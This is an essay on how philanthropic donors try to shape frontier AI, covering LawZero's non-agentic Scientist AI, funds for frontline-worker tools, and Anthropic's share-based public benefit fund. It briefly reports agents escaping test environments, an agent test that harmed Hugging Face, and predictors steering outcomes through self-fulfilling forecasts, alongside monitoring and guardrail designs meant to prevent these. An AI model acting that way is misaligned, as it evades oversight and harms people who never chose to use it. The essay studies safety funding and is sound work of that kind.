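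Amodei thinks companies can push one another towards better behaviour. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, he writes, and any company can copy a published safety technique. This would suit a donor well, since a small group could publish a technique and leave recruits and customers to spread it. Mowshowitz finds the recruiting story plausible but points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered. He also thinks Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards both more powerful AI and better safety.

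### Governments, employers and professions

Governments could require developers to do what recruits and customers can only encourage. Amodei now says no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He wants an American law that would require outside testing and let regulators block dangerous models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would also impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. The White House has supported some voluntary measures, including outside evaluators, but Trump's opposition makes binding limits much less likely. Donors could still develop tests and draft rules for a government that wanted them, much as the Rockefeller Foundation had wheat ready when drought led India's government to reconsider.

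Employers would pay for an augmentation tool if it made their workers more productive at a reasonable price. But they have less reason to pay extra for one that also makes workers more skilled, since workers can take those skills to another employer. A donor could reduce the employer's risk by developing the tool and showing that it works, but the employer might still prefer to automate the job.

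Professions may be more promising adopters in fields such as medicine and aviation, where the law already requires a qualified person to take responsibility. Doctors or mechanics could insist on tools that support their judgement. They would be protecting their pay as well as their skills, so customers might pay more than for a fully automated service. The history of American bioethics suggests that donors can do more when a profession has left a gap, and it isn't yet clear which professions will leave one.

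### Measuring a change and making it last

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a shared way to measure progress. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree not to push models past a set level of *perplexity* until safety monitoring catches up. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

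Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Under30CEO lists scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures presumably measure a related quantity, such as its logarithm.

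Pachocki concedes that the score does not directly track the tasks people care about, and that a model can become more capable through better reasoning without its score changing. Two models with the same score could also have very different uses, which is a further problem for a donor who wants to change AI's direction.

Progress on narrower problems is easier to check. Within days, a researcher can compare how often an agent escapes from a test environment before and after a repair. But counts can still be misleading. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, for example, but that number doesn't show how many serious ones remain.

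Researchers could also run a trial of an augmentation tool, giving one group of mechanics a tool that leads them through each repair and another group a tool that suggests what to check. A year later, they could test both groups without any tool to see which had learned more. The result would help in designing such tools, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model behind both.

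The fast replacement of AI models makes any change harder to preserve. Farmers could resow Borlaug's wheat, but a safeguard in one model is lost if the developer leaves it out of the next. However, fast replacement also lets a company that adopts a better method give it to all its users within months, without scrapping a factory or retraining a workforce.

The changes most likely to last are those that don't depend on a particular model, such as trained people, published methods, technical standards and laws. Diario TI notes that Amodei presented Anthropic's recent measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so a future chief executive could drop them. Standards last longer when a powerful organization refuses to accept anything else. Google's browser warnings gave website owners a reason to keep their encryption, and a large customer or a regulator could give AI developers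 a similar reason to meet a standard by rejecting models that had not passed an outside test. So far, demand for such tests comes mostly from voluntary agreements.

### Are the companies opponents?

*Autonomous agents*, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, are central to the companies' plans. An agent that can do a whole job is worth more to many customers than a tool that helps an employee do it, and the companies need to recover hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can drive companies into a "race to the bottom" on safety.

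OpenAI responded to its incidents by making agents safer to run. It restricted their internet access and expanded monitoring, but it also used agents to test the new defences. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A donor who wants agents to be safer is therefore offering companies something they need, but a donor who wants people to use fewer agents would be asking companies to give up a market, and should expect opposition from firms that can outspend any foundation.

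Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by being on time and going years without a crash. The Guggenheims helped build that kind of industry a century ago, when they paid for safer flying partly because frightened passengers would not buy tickets. AI companies have less of this incentive, because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, while an AI agent may harm people who never chose to use it. Hugging Face, for example, suffered from a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes. When the victims aren't customers, the company may lose few sales, so someone other than its customers has to hold it responsible.

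A donor might find allies among companies that use AI without building frontier models. Merck helped keep genome data free because it sold drugs rather than data. Under30CEO argues that companies selling applications could gain if the frontier slowed, because their products would go out of date more slowly. Some might support common standards or open tools for the same reason. But others will want more capable agents as soon as possible, so these companies are not a single interest group.

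### The pill or the genome race?

The development of frontier AI resembles the genome race much more than the development of the pill. Drug companies were avoiding contraceptives when McCormick began funding the research, and $40,000 was enough to change its course. AI companies are already competing to build the technology, as Celera and the public project competed to sequence the genome, so a donor is more likely to influence the terms on which people use it than whether it exists.

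AI donors are also in a much weaker position than the Wellcome Trust was. Wellcome's 1998 funding increase was about 90 cents for every dollar that Celera planned to invest, though over a longer period. The AI donors' $930 million is about an eighth of a cent for every dollar the four companies expect to invest in 2026 alone. Wellcome also had the American government as a partner, whose laboratories could do the same work as Celera. No public project of comparable size is trying to match the frontier developers.

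The Bermuda rule on sharing data is a more encouraging precedent, because it cost almost nothing. But Wellcome and the NIH could impose it on laboratories because those laboratories needed their grants, which AI companies don't. Governments have more power than donors over AI companies because they buy from them and regulate them, so an equivalent rule would probably have to come from a government, perhaps using tests that donors had paid to develop.

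Parts of AI resemble the pill in that a small team could do useful work that nobody else will pay for. Safety methods may be easier to spread than the pill was, since Searle hesitated for years, while AI developers already want better ways to control their agents. But because developers want these methods, they might soon have developed many of them themselves.

The genome race also had an end, because the public project had only one sequence to finish. AI development has no such endpoint, so a donor trying to keep up with the companies would have to keep spending for as long as they did.

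## What are donors trying to change in AI, and is there evidence that it works?

Since mid-2025, donors have pledged more than $2.5 billion to influence AI, in addition to $930 million in earlier gifts. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged another $25 billion. Most of this money is unspent. Pledges show only what donors hope to change, so a better test is whether any developer or government has acted differently because of a donor. A few have, but no donor has yet persuaded a leading developer to build a different kind of AI.

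### A different design

Yoshua Bengio, who belonged to Hinton's neural-network group at CIFAR, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Its aim is to build *non-agentic AI*, which is designed to answer, predict or explain without pursuing goals of its own. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LawZero had 15 staff and $30 million, enough to operate for about 18 months.

Bengio thinks the way companies train AI systems gives them goals that nobody intended. A model first learns to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way, and then is rewarded for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how his alternative, Scientist AI, would work.

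First, software would sort the training data into facts and claims. If someone writes on a website that a drug cures cancer, the software would record that the claim appeared there on a certain date, without marking it as true or false. Only direct measurements, completed calculations and proven statements would count as known facts.

A predictor would then learn to estimate how likely any statement is to be true:

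Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement, x is the context and D is the training data. P is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data, and Q is the predictor's estimate of it. The training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it rewards the predictor for explaining the data and never for what happens after people act on its answers. If a company rewarded a model whenever its published forecasts came true, the model could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. LawZero's predictor would not have this incentive because it would learn from a fixed set of data.

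Finally, ordinary computer code would decide whether to release each answer. It would ask the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely if it doesn't:

added risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If releasing an answer raised that probability from 0.1% to 1%, the added risk, measured as the increase in the natural log of the odds, would be about 2.3. If the designer had set the limit at 1, the code should withhold the answer. The same check could block a dangerous action by another company's agent, which is the first use LawZero has in mind.

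The safety argument is that very few of the predictors that training could produce would be dangerous. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate the same danger in answer to many different questions, and training doesn't encourage this. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One of these assumptions is consequence-invariance, which the researchers admit is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

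Consequence-invariance also doesn't rule out every kind of steering. In the paper's example, a number moves one step up or down at a time, with odds that depend partly on the predictor's own forecasts. A perfectly invariant predictor could guide the number to 0, because 0 stays the same when up and down are swapped. It could not guide the number to 10 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −10.

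Critics of earlier versions objected that a predictor that ignores the effects of its own answers will often be wrong. The new paper proposes a predictor whose answers remain true once people have heard them. More than one answer can meet this requirement. For example, if the system announced a 5% chance that a bank would fail, depositors might stay calm and 5% would be right, but if it announced 90%, they might rush to withdraw their money and make 90% right. Code outside the predictor would have to choose between the two, and although that choice would still affect the world, people could inspect the rules behind it.

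Little of this exists yet. The paper lists requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims, but gives no finished method. LawZero has published experiments showing that existing open models can detect when researchers tamper with their internal activity. This is useful safety research, but not a version of Scientist AI. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor.

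LawZero has had more success with governments. By August 2025 it had raised more than $35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, roughly six times as much. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report from TVN24. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing in Canada.

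This is the clearest case so far of governments following donors into AI. It resembles the Rockefeller Foundation's handover of its crop institutes to a group of governments, except that those institutes already had record harvests to show. Bengio originally planned to demonstrate the method and then convince "either donors or governments or AI labs" to pay for it at full scale (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). The two governments committed before the demonstration. The ministers quoted by LawZero (2026) talked as much about jobs and national independence in technology as about safety, and Bengio is one of the world's most famous computer scientists, so Canada might have supported him without the donors. The donors probably deserve some credit for funding the staff and theory that made LawZero a plausible recipient.

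No developer has adopted the Scientist AI design. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that companies were so focused on surviving the competition that they made only small changes to their current methods. Bengio claimed that Scientist AI might also be more capable. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies didn't yet understand the idea because he had not published the mathematics.

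Cost is another problem. Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, and training a frontier model would take billions of dollars. Even C$300 million won't pay for that, and critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that it would be irrational not to try when so much is at stake.

Customers want agents, so Bengio is now designing an agentic version, which would use the honest predictor to find the action most likely to achieve a user's goal safely. That could make the design much easier to sell, but donors would then be funding a safer way of building agents rather than an alternative to them.

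A new AI design doesn't always need donors. Yann LeCun, who also thinks the leading companies are on the wrong path, raised $1.03 billion from investors for his start-up in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is about 30 times what donors had given LawZero by the previous summer. Investors will pay for a different kind of AI if they expect to profit from it, so Bengio needed donors most for his safety theory.

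### Tools that help people do their work

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and other funders created NextLadder Ventures to spend $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Funders Commit $1 Billion Toward Developing AI Tools for Frontline Workers*, 2025). According to SHRM's *NextLadder Ventures*, the funders had each backed promising prototypes that never spread, and hoped to do better by pooling their money.

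Public defenders and social workers are a sensible choice of users. They have heavy caseloads and their employers have little money, so software companies have less reason to serve them than to serve corporate lawyers. Courts also require a qualified lawyer to represent a defendant, which should keep a tool for public defenders in a supporting role.

NextLadder announced its leadership and first investment areas only in May 2026, ten months after its launch. A press release from NextLadder Ventures (2026) describes a market for "navigation technology", which would give Americans personalised help with problems such as economic insecurity. These tools may be very useful, but those that guide people through the benefits system could replace some of the social workers they were supposed to assist. Fundable's *NextLadder Ventures*, an entry in an investor database, lists just two investments,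 Forage and Rasa Legal. There are no results to judge so far, and it's too early to expect any from a 15-year programme.

A smaller fund, run by the GitLab Foundation with OpenAI and others, is further along. It chose 16 non-profits from more than 800 applicants and gave each $250,000 ($4 million in all) and help from OpenAI's engineers, according to *GitLab Foundation and OpenAI Fund 16 Nonprofits Using AI for Jobs* (Cummings, 2026), a post on a software company's blog. The fund expects the projects to raise the lifetime earnings of 27,478 people by an average of $52,035, or $1.43 billion in total. A second post, *GitLab Foundation and OpenAI Just Bet $10 Million* (Cummings, 2026), rightly calls these figures "projections, not results". Even 1% of those gains would be worth more than three times the grants. But some of these people would have found better jobs anyway, and only a comparison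 with similar people who didn't get the tools could show how many.

Donors have spent much less on tools that help people reason. One example is the $9 million that CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, won in April 2026 to take its Digital Democracy tool beyond California, according to Observer. The award came from a $10 million competition by Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in AI. The tool analyses legislators' votes and campaign donations so that journalists and voters can see what their representatives are doing. Few companies would build this for profit, and CalMatters already has a working version, so it looks like a sensible gift. It is harder to tell whether voters who use the tool make better decisions.

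### People the market leaves out

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* reports that 40% each will go to education and health, 10% to agriculture, and 10% to digital projects such as collecting language data. Speech recognition has an error rate of less than 6% in English and over ten times as high in Yoruba, a major West African language. The foundation wants AI to work in every language within 12 to 18 months.

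The language work resembles Rockefeller's rice biotechnology programme, which applied existing science to a crop that most researchers had ignored. Its results may also spread more easily than new rice varieties. If a grantee publishes good recordings of Yoruba with accurate transcripts, any company can use them to train its next model, and everyone who uses the model benefits. Progress is also easy to check, because anyone can measure the error rate again in 18 months. Companies might eventually have collected the recordings themselves, but they have less incentive to do so because Yoruba speakers have much less money to spend on software than English speakers do.

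Most of the $1 billion is for schools and clinics, where progress will probably be slower. A ministry of health has to buy the tool, train nurses to use it and keep it running after the grant ends. The Gates Foundation has faced this problem before, when AGRA could pay for seed but not for the irrigation African farmers needed.

The foundation has also joined Anthropic in committing $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's model, Claude, to screen possible vaccines and support health workers and farmers. These programmes make it easier for poor people to benefit from an existing product. They would change the technology itself only if Anthropic also improved Claude for those people's languages or needs.

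### Public alternatives and outside pressure

Current AI, a $400 million body, was launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Palfrey. It is meant to support AI in the public interest across many countries. Its mix of public, private and charitable backers resembles that of Let's Encrypt, whose sponsors all gained from a shared service. But Current AI has a much broader purpose than Let's Encrypt, which offered one product that websites plainly lacked. It isn't clear how much Current AI has spent.

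Humanity AI is more openly critical of the companies. In October 2025 its ten member foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, committed $500 million over five years to reduce developers' influence over AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security. The members also planned a shared fund for 2026. Since they can count grants in areas they already supported, the $500 million may include money they would have spent anyway.

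Donors are most likely to gain influence as American bioethicists did, by having trained people and practical proposals ready when governments want advice. There is some evidence that this can work on AI. The Ford Foundation supports groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which pressed the US tax authority to stop requiring facial recognition for account logins, and the agency dropped the requirement. This account comes from a funder, in an Observer article by the leaders of Ford and Omidyar, *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), and other critics were also pressing the agency. California's attorney general also negotiated conditions with OpenAI after the petition that the Omidyar Network had supported.

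Both campaigns began before Humanity AI existed and must have cost far less than $500 million. In each case the donors supported people who were making a specific demand of an official with the power to grant it. A general campaign to put people first gives officials less to act on.

Palfrey acknowledges that a foundation could spend all its money in a year and still fall short of what AI requires. He concludes that foundations must work together, but even together they need governments to make anything compulsory.

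### Safety and resilience

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that studies alignment. This is its largest grant for technical AI safety, and nearly half of what it had given to its whole AI programme by 2023. Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient Giving with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, argues that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentive to deploy it safely. Resolution is too new to have results.

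Older grants to the field have had some effect on a developer. OpenAI says the review by METR and Redwood Research led it to repair its safeguards. This is the best evidence that philanthropy has changed what a frontier company does. The case resembles the Guggenheims' work on safer flying, because OpenAI already wanted to avoid accidents and needed people who could help.

Other donors are funding defences outside the companies. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $10 million in exploratory grants to at least 13 organisations working on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Its press release describes planned work, including on deepfakes and protection against technological surprises, but reports no results.

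The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of them. Observer reported that the foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience", a programme that covers model safety, protection for young users and preparation for biological threats. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfil. In 2025 it granted much less, giving $40.5 million to 208 non-profits, an average of about $195,000 each.

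Much of the foundation's money is for beneficial uses of AI, such as research on Alzheimer's disease. These could do enormous good without affecting how OpenAI designs its models. Work on model safety might affect how they are designed. But Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI, and he seems unlikely to fund people whose main aim is to stop the company.

### Donors whose money comes from AI

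On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026) calculates in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that these shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Anthropic's co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, and the company matches employees' donations of shares. In all, about 20% of Anthropic is meant for public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the same valuation, that would be worth $400 billion, 16 times the OpenAI Foundation's pledge.

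A donor on this scale is no longer small, even next to the AI companies. But the money exists only while investors think the companies will succeed, and the design of Anthropic's fund makes it especially sensitive to the company's valuation. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above an undisclosed baseline. If the baseline were $2 trillion and the company grew by 50% twice, to $4.5 trillion, the fund's stake could rise from 5% to 9%. The stake's value would then roughly quadruple, from $100 billion to $405 billion, while the company's value would slightly more than double.

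If a law that slowed AI development cut Anthropic's value by a quarter, the original stake would lose $25 billion, more than 150 times Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The people running the fund might sincerely support such a law, but it would leave them with a quarter less to spend on the poor or the sick.

Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead. An investor quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* suspects that the arrangement will give voting power to whoever controls the fund. This worry is reasonable, because Anthropic will own the fund outright and had not said who would run it. Critics close to the Trump White House object to the founders' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good.

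Some gifts also help the donor's business. Fortune (2026) describes Claude Corps, in which Anthropic pays fellows to work with at least 400 non-profits and gives each host $10,000 and free use of Claude. NextLadder also plans to help its grantees use Claude, according to The Loeb Center's *Funders commit $1B toward developing AI tools for frontline workers* (2025). Non-profits that build their work around one company's model may later have to pay that company's prices. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori bought computing worth $108.3 million from CoreWeave and gave it to universities and non-profits. Nvidia is a major investor in CoreWeave.

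The companies can fairly answer part of this criticism. Free software is still useful to a charity that could not have afforded it, and Anthropic could have kept the shares for its investors. It compares the extra shares to the awards companies often give executives for growth, except that the public would benefit. AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that "bolder approaches may be needed" to address AI's effects on jobs, beyond the $200 million it has already committed. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That should reassure people who fear the shares will be used to buy weaker regulation, though it also prevents the fund from campaigning for stronger rules.

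Independent foundations can have the same conflict of interest. Ford and the Omidyar Network bought shares in Anthropic before they joined Humanity AI, a coalition that wants to reduce developers' influence. They argued that Anthropic took safety seriously and that a good investment could serve their mission as well as earn a return. Shareholders can also ask a company questions that outsiders can't. But the foundations' stakes will be worth less if the coalition takes power or business away from Anthropic.

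The conflict of interest matters more for some gifts than for others. Anthropic loses nothing if its money pays for vaccines, and it gains if somebody invents a cheaper way to monitor agents. It has much less reason to fund a design that would replace Claude. Nvidia, by contrast, can sell chips to whoever wins, much as Merck could sell drugs no matter who sequenced the genome. It has donated computing to LawZero (LawZero, July 2026) and invested in LeCun's start-up.

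The simplest remedy is to sell the shares. The System Development Foundation did this in 1980 and spent the proceeds on science of its choosing. If Anthropic's fund sold most of its stake soon after receiving it and appointed independent trustees, it could support slower or less agentic AI development without shrinking its budget. But it would miss any later rise in the share price, which the fund's terms seem designed to capture.

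### Should they bet like Weaver?

With this much money coming, some people want donors to take bigger risks. The FreakTakes essay that presents Warren Weaver as a model for the OpenAI Foundation proposes choosing a few exceptional people, giving each a very young field, and leaving them alone for years. It suggests funding new scientific fields, instruments for biology, and practical experiments that universities neglect. It argues that AI's donors can afford several Weavers at once, but can't afford to fund so many fields that they would include the right one by chance. A footnote makes a possible exception for cheaper subjects such as the social sciences, where even $1 billion a year might be enough to diversify.

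The proposal is mainly to use AI wealth to advance science. It would change how companies design AI only if donors chose AI design as one of the fields to fund, as some already have. Resolution and LawZero are both large bets on a young area of research, and LawZero needs concentrated funding because small grants can't buy enough computing power to test its design.

Weaver's own grants were less concentrated than the essay implies. He spread his money over many small grants within his chosen field, so he lost little if any one of them failed. A donor who copied him in AI safety would fund LawZero's approach alongside several rivals and expect most of them to fail. The OpenAI Foundation could easily afford to do this, since its planned spending for 2026 would pay for six projects the size of Resolution, at $160 million each.
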